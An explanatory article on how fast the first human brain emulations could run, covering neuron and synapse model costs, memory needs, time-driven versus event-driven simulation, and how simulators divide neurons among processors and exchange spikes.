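# How fast the first brain emulations could run: limits set by processors, power and money

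## Brain emulation and what it means to run one faster

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on a computer. Older writing calls the result an upload, and some newer writing calls it an em. Chemistry fixes the speed of a living brain, but an emulation can run at whatever speed its hardware allows, so an emulated person could in principle think a hundred times more slowly than a living one, or a hundred times faster.

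### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. Each keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long thin fibre whose branches reach other neurons. The contact between a branch and the next neuron is a synapse, usually a tiny gap that the signal crosses in chemical form. Some synapses raise the receiving neuron's voltage towards the threshold and others lower it. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, put the human total at 100 trillion synapses, a little over a thousand per neuron. The count is uncertain, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) allowed for ten times as many in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

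*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple model of the fruit-fly brain. Each neuron is represented mainly by a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, resets, and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike affects the receiving neuron 1.8 milliseconds later, with a strength proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells. With these values, a single spike would make a resting neuron fire only if it arrived through roughly 160 synapses at once, so firing normally takes many spikes close together.

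To run such a model, the computer repeats a short routine. It advances every voltage by one time step, commonly 0.1 millisecond of brain time, then finds the neurons that have crossed the threshold and delivers their spikes to the neurons downstream. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse is called a synaptic event. With steps of 0.1 millisecond, the routine runs ten thousand times for each second of brain time.

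### Emulation and simulation

Many programs imitate people without containing anything like a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model a simulation if it matches the outward results, and an emulation if it also matches the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a stricter definition. Let *f* be the rule that takes a brain's present state and its inputs to its next state, and *g* the rule that turns the state into outputs. A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* also matches *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and then the smallest initial error grows until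 the copy diverges from the original. Since people remain themselves despite the noise in their brains, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it would include the wiring that stores the person's memories.

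How much detail counts as "suitable" remains open. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum states, and an informal poll at their 2007 workshop favoured the range from spiking neurons to the chemistry inside cells. They added that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, since nobody will yet know what a model can safely leave out. A first-generation emulation, meaning the earliest working human one on the hardware of its day, could therefore need the most computing power to run. Whether it would also be conscious has no bearing on its speed.

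### Where emulation stands in late 2026

The most complete working models so far are of the fruit fly, and they reproduce only part of its behaviour. They are built from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons and compared the results with living flies. For 106 types of cell, the model predicted with better than 90% accuracy whether activating that type would make the fly extend its feeding tube. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put 172,433 neurons in a simulated body, which reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18% after they scrambled the wiring. A month later, in *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the nervous systems of a female and a male fly, which produced reflexes, leg rhythms and steering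 commands, but no coordinated six-legged walking or stable flight. He also rebuilt the odour experiment and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule, to which the network contributed a single number. Minnick and colleagues had cautioned that their tests did not show the connectome computing the turn. At human scale, Feng and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons, but their model does not copy any particular person's brain. They derived it from magnetic resonance images, which cannot show individual synapses, and their program regenerates the synapses by rule as it needs them. Sandberg and Bostrom had already called an earlier model that generated its connections on demand ill suited to emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that researchers had imaged at synaptic resolution by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre. In May 2026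 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as likely a few decades away.

### The speed factor

An emulation's speed factor is the number of seconds of brain time it simulates in one second of clock time. At a speed factor of 1, the emulation runs as fast as a living person's brain. Most simulation papers report the inverse, called the real-time factor, so a smaller number means a faster simulation. For example, a real-time factor of 4 is a speed factor of 0.25.

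| Speed factor | Clock time for one day of experience | Experience in one calendar year | How long one second outside feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 days | under 4 days | a hundredth of a second |
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year | 1 second |
| 100 | 14.4 minutes | 100 years | 1 minute 40 seconds |

Running a brain emulation faster or slower does not change its thoughts. The model passes through the same states in the same order, but in less or more time. If its virtual surroundings run at the same rate, the emulated person cannot tell how fast they are running until they interact with the outside world. A slow emulation needs an equally slow environment, which takes less computing power to run.

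An emulation running at 0.01 times human speed would take five minutes to find an answer that takes a person three seconds. Neuroscientists could still learn a great deal from it, but it could not hold a normal conversation, and if a robot body it controlled tripped, the body would hit the floor before the emulation noticed. At human speed, an emulation could talk, work and use ordinary machines alongside people.

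A faster emulation is the same person with more time. At 100 times human speed, it would finish an eight-hour working day in under five minutes and ten years of solitary thought in about five weeks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how, to a fast upload, the world seems sluggish, computers seem slower, and communication delays make the Earth feel bigger. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that emulations at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. The same arithmetic gives 150 kilometres at 100 times human speed. A fast emulation also gets no more done when its work has to wait for a chemical reaction, a delivery or a slower colleague.

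### Processors, memory and networks

A processor is a chip that carries out instructions, and a modern one has many cores that work at once. A CPU is a general-purpose processor, while a GPU has more but simpler units and is good at doing the same arithmetic on many values together. A node is one computer in a cluster, with one or more processors and its own memory. Memory holds the data in current use, which in a brain model is mostly the synapses. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move per second, either from memory to processor or from one node to another. Latency is the fixed time any message takes to arrive, however short the message is. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the number of additions or multiplications a machine can do each second on numbers with a fractional part.

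LineShine, the supercomputer in Shenzhen that Feng and colleagues used, illustrates these terms. Each node has two processors with 304 cores each and a peak of about 120 trillion FLOP/s. The node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The fast memory can supply the two processors with a combined 8 terabytes a second or so, while the node's network connections carry 0.2 terabytes a second, a fortieth as much. A message to a neighbouring point in the network takes 1.07 microseconds (millionths of a second). Data therefore moves much faster within a node than between nodes, and a brain model too big for one node has to send spikes over the slower network connections.

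### The argument in steps

The case for expecting speed from early emulations, with its built-in limit, runs as follows.

1. Neurons work in parallel. What a neuron does next depends on its own state and on the spikes that have reached it, so a computer can update all of them for the same time step independently.
2. Many processors can therefore share the work. Each takes some of the neurons and synapses, and passes on the spikes that the others need.
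3. Speed is then something an operator can buy. Twice as many processors, each with half as many neurons, finish a time step in roughly half the time. They draw about twice the power while they run.
4. The first emulations will therefore run as fast as the available chips, power and money allow, until communication between processors sets a ceiling.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that brain models are naturally suited to parallel simulation and that well-written simulators tend to speed up in proportion to the number of processors. They named high connectivity as the main obstacle, because so many neurons send signals to neurons on other processors. Hanson's 1994 essay described uploads running at many times the speed of ordinary brains, which would require paying for faster hardware, and worked through an example with hypothetical nanomechanical computers at about 260 times human speed. *The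 Age of Em* stated that hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, over a range that Hanson estimated extends to a million or more times human speed.

The ceiling exists because each millisecond of brain time must be computed from the state at the end of the previous one, however many processors share the neurons. A processor cannot safely simulate past the moment a spike is due to arrive until it has received that spike. In the fly model, a spike has 1.8 milliseconds of brain time to reach its target. At a speed of 1, that is also 1.8 milliseconds of real time, which is ample. At 100 it is 18 microseconds, and at 1,000 it is 1.8 microseconds, more than half of which is taken up by a single hop across LineShine's network. Adding nodes would give each processor less to compute but would not make the message arrive sooner.

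Steps 1 to 3 cover how an operator could make an emulation faster, but not how fast the first one would run to begin with. The two sources of the argument rely on different grounds for that starting speed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought even early emulations would probably run close to real time, based on the simulations of their day. Most of those ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology and a few came close to real time, a spread they attributed to researchers' habit of choosing models that fit their computers and accepting whatever waiting time is tolerable. This is weak support for a human emulation, because a researcher short of computing power can simulate a smaller patch of cortex, but emulating a particular person requires simulating the whole brain.

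Hanson's 1994 scenario has fast uploads because it assumes that a good enough model of brain cells arrives only "after we have human-level hardware". If so, and if the gap is long, computing will be cheap by the time the first scan is ready, and high speeds will be affordable from the start. If scanning and modelling mature early instead, the first emulation could be slow and fill an entire data centre. Hanson also saw that owners might not want much higher speeds even if they could afford them. The first uploads would work mostly with ordinary people and with machinery built for human speeds, so running them much faster might not justify the cost of the extra hardware.

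Views on the main hardware limit have also changed. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected storage to be manageable and processing power to be the more serious problem for running emulations in real time. By 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues judged that raw processing power was no longer the main constraint for mammal-sized brains, and that the main hardware bottlenecks were memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors.

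## How much computation and memory one second of brain time takes

An emulation's speed depends on how many operations its computer can carry out each second, and on how many operations it takes to compute one second of brain time. For a program that advances every neuron and synapse in fixed steps, a second of brain time costs:

operations = (neurons × operations per neuron update × updates per second) + (synapses × operations per synapse update × updates per second)

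The total is also the FLOP/s needed for a speed factor of 1. A speed factor of 10 needs ten times as many, and a speed factor of 0.1 needs a tenth.

For a brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, simulated in steps of 0.1 millisecond, the main unknown is how much computation a single update takes. That depends on how much of the biology the model has to include.

### What a neuron costs

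The cheapest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind that Shiu and colleagues used for the fruit fly. It is a point neuron, meaning that it ignores the cell's shape and gives the whole cell a single voltage, V. Between spikes the voltage follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly V leaks back to it, I is the current arriving from the synapses and R is the membrane's electrical resistance. An update takes only a few additions and multiplications. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time, and the upper figure works out at four per 0.1-millisecond step. At that rate, 86 billion point neurons take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of brain time. (10¹⁵ is a one followed by 15 zeros, or a thousand trillion.)

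A real spike happens because channels in the membrane open and close, letting charged sodium and potassium atoms through. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, calculates these currents:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

The three terms after I are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, each g is the largest conductance a current can have, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on the voltage, so the program has to track four changing quantities and calculate several exponentials at every step. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich,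 2004), whose comparison Sandberg and Bostrom reproduced, estimates that this model needs 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, against 5 for the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron.

One voltage cannot describe a whole neuron, because the dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input, can be at quite different voltages from the cell body at the same moment. A compartment model divides the cell into sections, gives each its own voltage and channels, and adds the current that flows between neighbouring sections. Some models use thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues chose five for their more detailed scenario, since two to five may be enough to capture how dendrites and cell body interact. If each compartment takes as many operations as a single Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, 86 billion five-compartment neurons take about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, 150 times as many as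 the point neurons.

Researchers disagree about these counts. Izhikevich estimated that his own two-variable model needs 13 operations per millisecond and can reproduce 21 features of real firing, two more than the Hodgkin-Huxley model. According to Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), the field accepted for more than a decade that Izhikevich's model needed as little computation as leaky integrate-and-fire and less than Hodgkin-Huxley. But Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the time steps must be for accurate solutions, and found that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models then need about the same amount of computation. Leaky integrate-and-fire still needed the least. The choice of time step has a large effect on any such comparison. *The step size impact on the computational cost of spiking neuron* reports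 that the amount of computation follows a power law in the length of the step. The dispute matters less for a whole brain, because most of the computation goes into simulating the synapses.

### What a synapse costs

The simplest synapse model is a fixed number, the weight. When a spike arrives, the current into the receiving neuron jumps by that amount. A real synapse's effect builds up and fades over time, which many models copy with an alpha function, (t/τ)e^(1−t/τ), that rises to a peak at time τ and then decays. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike also uses up part of a store of resources that then refills, so successive spikes in a rapid burst have less and less effect. Zanichelli and colleagues combined alpha-function synapses with point neurons, and Tsodyks-Markram synapses with five-compartment neurons.

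They also say that far fewer studies have measured how much computation synapse models need than have done so for neuron models. The number of synapses still allows a rough minimum estimate. If a program updates 100 trillion synapses 10,000 times per second of brain time, even one operation per update comes to 10¹⁸ operations per second of brain time, about twice what all the five-compartment neurons need. The table assumes ten operations per update, a round figure for illustration.

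| Part of the model | Assumed cost | Operations per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion point neurons | 4 per step | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 86 billion five-compartment neurons | 600 per step | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 trillion synapses, updated at every step | 10 per step | 10¹⁹ |
| 100 trillion synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 10 per spike, 1 spike per second | 10¹⁵ |

### Time-driven and event-driven simulation

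The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000 because a time-driven simulation updates everything at every step, while an event-driven simulation keeps a queue of upcoming events, such as spikes due to arrive, and jumps from one to the next.

Most synapses are idle most of the time. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, an estimate of how much the brain communicates internally, multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, giving 18 to 640 trillion synaptic events per second. At 10,000 simulation steps per second, a synapse that receives one spike per second has nothing new to process in 9,999 of them. Its state still changes between spikes, as the last spike's effect fades or its resources refill, but these changes follow a known curve. The program can therefore store the time of the last spike and calculate the accumulated change when the next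 one arrives. This reduces the number of synapse updates by a factor equal to the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate.

Event-driven updating also reduces traffic between memory and processor. If each synapse takes ten bytes, a time-driven program has to read 10¹⁹ bytes per second of brain time, while an event-driven one has to read about 10¹⁵ if each neuron fires once per second.

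Neurons gain much less, since each one collects spikes from all its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom considered a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second. Ten thousand spikes then arrive every second, as many as there are 0.1-millisecond steps, so updating the neuron at each arrival is no cheaper than updating it on the clock. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron is also hard to skip ahead, because its voltage and gates keep changing between spikes and no simple formula gives their later values. A common compromise is to update neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrive. The cost is then:

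operations = (neurons × operations per neuron update × updates per second) + (synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike)

With the table's figures, this cuts the operations for a brain of point neurons from 10¹⁹ to about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, a factor of more than 2,000. A brain of five-compartment neurons still needs about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a reduction of only twentyfold, because its neurons are still updated at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated a drop of several orders of magnitude even for the five-compartment model, which would require neurons that take fewer operations, or synapses that take more, than the table assumes.

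The advantage shrinks when neurons fire often. At 100 spikes per second, the saving on synapses falls from ten thousandfold to a hundredfold, and the program also has to spend time managing a hundred times as many events. Some neurons are also joined by gap junctions, direct electrical contacts through which one cell's voltage continuously affects the other's. The program has no separate events to wait for at these junctions, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they greatly increase the computation a simulation needs.

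### The 2025 estimate for a human brain

In the summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The computing figure matches ten operations per synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step if the brain has 100 trillion synapses, or about three if it has 320 trillion. Their figures for the mouse, 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for roughly 220 billion synapses, imply between two and five. The estimate therefore seems to describe a time-driven simulation in which synapse updates take up nearly all the computation, and efficient event-driven software could reduce the computation needed.

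Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, from the same project, gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a typical digital neuron and its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten to a hundred times less than the estimate above. Both estimates are calculated from model equations. Real simulations reach only part of a computer's peak speed, so the hardware needs a higher peak speed than either estimate.

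The 2025 models leave out several things that a faithful emulation may need:

- long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories
- neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that alters how large groups of neurons respond
- glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which also influence signalling

Anyone talking to the emulation would notice the lack of long-term plasticity most, because the emulation could remember its childhood but would retain nothing of the conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation with no synaptic change at all would be severely confused.

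The computation and memory these processes would add depend on how fast they are and where they happen. Slow processes need little computation. Changes in gene activity, for instance, take minutes to hours, and updating a quantity once a second takes a ten-thousandth as much computation as updating it every 0.1 millisecond. Anything that every synapse must store takes a lot of memory, however slowly it changes. One extra 32-bit number per synapse adds 0.4 petabytes. Learning rules range from a simple adjustment of the weight to chemical models that track more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a handful of quantities per synapse to cover most of what experiments have observed, but they had no firm estimate.

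Simulating the body and its surroundings adds very little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 100 teraFLOP/s (10¹⁴ FLOP/s) for a detailed body and several hundred teraFLOP/s for an environment convincing to all the senses. Together that is less than a ten-thousandth of 10 exaFLOP/s.

### Levels of detail

If a faithful emulation needs more biological detail than the 2025 models contain, it could require far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what emulating a human brain in real time would require at most of their eleven levels of detail. The last column of the table below divides their figures by 10 exaFLOP/s to show how long a computer running at that speed would take to emulate one second of brain time.

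| Level of detail | FLOP/s for real time | Memory | Clock time per second of brain time at 10 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 petabytes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 5. Electrical activity in compartments | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 17 minutes |
| 6. Small molecules in the cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes | 12 days |
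| 7. Proteins | 10²⁶ | 10,000 petabytes | 4 months |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100,000 petabytes | 3 years |
| 9. Where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 1 million petabytes | 3,200 years |

The range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s covers levels 3 to 9. Tracking single molecules, at level 10, would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* notes that the levels the 2007 workshop participants found most plausible correspond to 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so even their preferred range spans a factor of ten million.

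The figure for spiking neurons is probably ten times too low. Sandberg and Bostrom derived it from 10¹⁵ synapses, ten operations per synapse and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they printed. The corrected figure equals the 2025 estimate, but partly by luck. They assumed ten times as many synapses as the table of computing requirements above and steps ten times as long, and these differences cancel out.

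The jump to level 5 comes mainly from simulating the dendrites in more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse, where Zanichelli and colleagues assumed five. They also allowed 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, about eight times Izhikevich's figure. A 2006 review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite gives some support for using fewer compartments. It concluded that model neurons with only a few can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites. But a model can perform those computations and still fail to reproduce a particular person, and nobody has yet shown how many compartments are needed to do that. Zanichelli and colleagues allow that highly detailed models could need hundreds per neuron.

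Estimates for the much smaller brains of insects also rise with the level of detail. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts a fruit-fly brain at 10⁹ FLOP/s for a network model that ignores what happens inside each neuron. Using a Hodgkin-Huxley model for each of its roughly 140,000 neurons, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, raises the total to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, with each neuron treated as a single compartment.

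For a computer of fixed size, the speed factor is the number of FLOP/s it delivers divided by the number of operations in a second of brain time. A more detailed model that needs a thousand times as many operations therefore runs a thousand times slower. A machine that could run a 10¹⁹-operation model at human speed would run a 10²²-operation model at 0.001 of human speed, and a ten-minute conversation would take almost a week. So a forecast of an emulation's speed can be no more precise than the estimate of how much detail the emulation needs. The low-detail end of the table is a less reliable guide to speed, because the 0.1 milliseconds at level 3 holds only if processors never wait for data from one another.

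### Matching what the brain can do

Some estimates for "the brain" are much lower. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of one brain region, and using physical limits on what the brain could compute with its energy supply.

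Carlsmith asked how much computation is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. That software could work quite differently from a brain, so it need not be an emulation. The bottom of his range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, allows only one operation per synapse every ten seconds of brain time, assuming 100 trillion synapses. He also assumed sufficient memory and bandwidth, and cautioned that his figures alone are not enough to determine which real computers could do the job.

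*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent" but states that the unit does not imply that this much computing would reproduce a human mind.

Low figures like these could apply to later emulations, once researchers learn which details they can leave out, but they are a poor guide to the first ones.

### The minimum amount of memory

The computing rate an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, but the memory it needs is the same at any speed. The computer always has to store the whole brain, including which neurons each synapse connects, how strong the synapse is and what state it is in. At a speed factor of 0.001, the 2025 estimate of 10 exaFLOP/s falls to 10 petaFLOP/s, but the emulation still needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

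Nearly all of that memory is for synapses. The total of 1 to 3 petabytes works out to 10 to 30 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes per synapse, four for the connection and four for its state, but arrived at 8 petabytes because they assumed ten times as many synapses. A five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with four 32-bit numbers per compartment takes 80 bytes, so 86 billion neurons need only about 7 terabytes, less than a hundredth of the total. Schons's range of 1 to 100 kilobytes per neuron, synapses included, gives between 0.09 and 9 petabytes for the whole brain.

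The memory requirement sets a minimum size for the machine. Each LineShine node has 576 gigabytes of fast and slow memory combined, so 1 to 3 petabytes would fill about 1,700 to 5,200 nodes. At their peak rate, the processors in those nodes would supply 2 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for a speed factor of 0.02 to 0.06 on the 10-exaFLOP/s estimate. An operator content with a slower emulation could leave processors idle but would still need all the nodes for their memory. Adding nodes for speed does not require a second copy of the brain, because each node can hold a smaller share of it.

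An operator could also move part of the data to disks, which are cheaper, but the processors would then wait much longer for it. The only way to avoid storing most of the connections is to regenerate them. Izhikevich did this in 2005 for a simulation of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. The synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. A cluster of 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second. He could regenerate the wiring because a rule had produced it. No short rule can regenerate the connections of a scanned brain, so an emulation of a particular person has to store them.

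## How neurons are divided among processors

Simulators split a brain model too big for one computer among many running copies of the same program, called processes. Each process simulates some of the neurons. Processes cannot read each other's memory, so they must send spikes to each other as messages. Most simulators do this through MPI, the Message Passing Interface, a standard that nearly all computer clusters support. Each computer in a cluster, called a node, may run one process or several. Each process usually divides its work among threads, which run on different cores but share memory.

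### One cycle of a parallel simulation

NEST, an open-source simulator that many neuroscientists use, repeats a cycle of four phases, which Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, describe:

1. Deliver: the process takes the spikes it has received and adds their effects to the inputs of its own neurons.
2. Update: it advances those neurons in time and records which of them fire.
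3. Collocate: it gathers the new spikes in a buffer, ready to send.
4. Communicate: all the processes exchange spikes, and the next cycle begins.

Each neuron belongs to one process. In the usual arrangement, which *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) follows, that process stores the neuron's voltage and other changing values, and all its incoming synapses. The record for a synapse is short. In the GPU version of NEST, according to *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023), it holds the ID numbers of the sending and receiving neurons, the input port, the weight, the delay and a group number for synapses that can change.

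Storing synapses at the receiving end keeps messages short. A neuron may have thousands of targets, but when it fires, its process only has to send the neuron's number once to each process that holds at least one target. The receiving process then looks up the targets in its own memory. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a simulator for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, explains that if synapses are stored with the sender instead, several processes may hold synapses onto the same neuron and have to keep their copies of its state in agreement.

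### An example with eight neurons

Suppose four processors, A to D, share eight neurons. Each processor runs one process and stores the synapses in its row:

| Processor | Neurons | Incoming synapses and their delays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 8 → 1 (1.1 ms), 1 → 5 (1.4 ms) |
| B | 2, 6 | 1 → 2 (1.0 ms), 1 → 6 (1.8 ms) |
| C | 3, 7 | 6 → 3 (2.0 ms), 1 → 7 (1.2 ms) |
| D | 4, 8 | 2 → 4 (1.5 ms), 3 → 8 (1.3 ms) |

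The time step is 0.1 milliseconds and the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, so the processors compute ten steps between exchanges.

In the first millisecond, neuron 1 fires at 0.3 milliseconds. Processor A itself schedules the input to neuron 5 to arrive at 1.7 milliseconds. It adds "neuron 1, 0.3 ms" to the outgoing buffer for B and C. It adds no message for D, because neuron 1 has no synapses there.

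At 1 millisecond the processors exchange their buffers. B looks up neuron 1, finds two synapses, and schedules inputs to neuron 2 at 1.3 milliseconds and neuron 6 at 2.1 milliseconds. C schedules an input to neuron 7 at 1.5 milliseconds, so two messages are enough for three synapses on other processors.

Suppose the new input makes neuron 2 fire at 1.4 milliseconds. B sends this spike to D at the next exchange, at 2 milliseconds, and D schedules the input to neuron 4 to arrive at 2.9 milliseconds. The input to neuron 6 stays in B's memory until the third cycle.

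No spike can arrive too late in this scheme. Even if a neuron fires at the start of a cycle, its spike takes at least a millisecond to affect another neuron, and by then the exchange has happened.

### How often processors must exchange spikes

The time between exchanges can be as long as the minimum delay, the shortest delay of any synapse in the model. In the fruit-fly model, every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds, or 18 steps, to arrive. Its processors would therefore need about 560 exchanges per second of brain time, instead of 10,000 with an exchange at every step.

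Mammal brains have a much wider range of delays. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) gives a fraction of a millisecond for neurons a few micrometres apart and several milliseconds for connections between brain regions. The shortest delay sets the interval between spike exchanges for the whole model, and in some models it is no longer than a time step. The cortical microcircuit model, a standard speed test, represents the cortex under one square millimetre with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, give its shortest delay as 0.1 milliseconds, the same as its time step. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* describes a model of 32 areas of monkey cortex whose shortest delay was also too short for spikes to be exchanged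 only once a millisecond, as other groups had done while computing in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

In CerebroSim, the program that simulated 86 billion neurons on the LineShine supercomputer, Feng and colleagues found that the delay between a neuron firing and the effect on its targets averaged 75.7 time steps and ranged from 1 to 354. Exchanging every spike at the minimum delay would therefore deliver most of them long before the receiving neurons need them.

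### Which neurons go to which processor

The simplest way to assign neurons is round-robin, which deals them out in turn, as in the example above. Every process gets nearly the same number of neurons and a similar mixture of types. But neighbouring neurons, which are often connected and have the shortest delays, end up on different processors, so all the processors have to exchange spikes at the shortest interval.

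The alternative is to keep each brain region together. Lober and colleagues tested this in NEST with a model based on the visual areas of monkey cortex, placing each area on its own node. The shortest delay was 0.1 milliseconds within an area and 1 millisecond between areas. Spikes within an area stayed on its node, so the nodes could exchange spikes only once every ten cycles.

The main benefit was less waiting. In an ordinary exchange, no process can continue until the slowest one has finished its cycle. Lober and colleagues found that sending the data took much less time than the communication phase as a whole, and that waiting for the slowest process made up most of the difference. They estimated the total run time as

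run time = Sμ + Sξσ

where S is the number of cycles, μ is the average time a process takes for one cycle, and σ is the standard deviation of that time. ξ is the number of standard deviations by which the slowest process typically exceeds the average, and it grows with the number of processes. The second term is the waiting time. If the processes exchange spikes only every D cycles, slow and fast cycles partly cancel out in between, and the waiting time falls to Sξσ/√D.

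For D = 10, the formula predicts 68% less waiting, but Lober and colleagues measured 48% less on 128 nodes. The formula assumes that each process's speed varies at random from one cycle to the next, whereas in practice some processes stayed slow for thousands of cycles. Transferring the data took 76% less time, because a few large messages travel more efficiently than many small ones. Delivering spikes took 25% less time, because more of each neuron's targets lay next to one another in memory. Altogether, the run time fell by up to 30%.

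This test suited the method, since every node received an area of the same size, with about 130,000 neurons. Real brain regions differ in size, wiring and activity. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a human-scale simulation of the same name from Fudan University in Shanghai. The simulation divides the brain into cubes three millimetres across, called voxels, some of which have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others. Each neuron in the cortex has 1,000 incoming synapses on average, but each neuron in the cerebellum has only 100. Two processors with equal numbers of neurons can therefore have very different amounts of work.

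Uneven firing adds to the imbalance. A neuron that fires 30 times a second causes 30 times as many synaptic events as one that fires once a second. With round-robin assignment, a burst of activity in one region adds a little work to every processor. If the region is assigned to only a few processors, they fall behind and the others have to wait. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that round-robin balances the load best when structure and activity are the same throughout the network, but that it makes no use of the brain's regional organisation. Users of their GPU version of NEST have to balance the load themselves. An emulated person's brain activity would also shift between regions from one task to the next, so no fixed assignment could stay balanced all the time.

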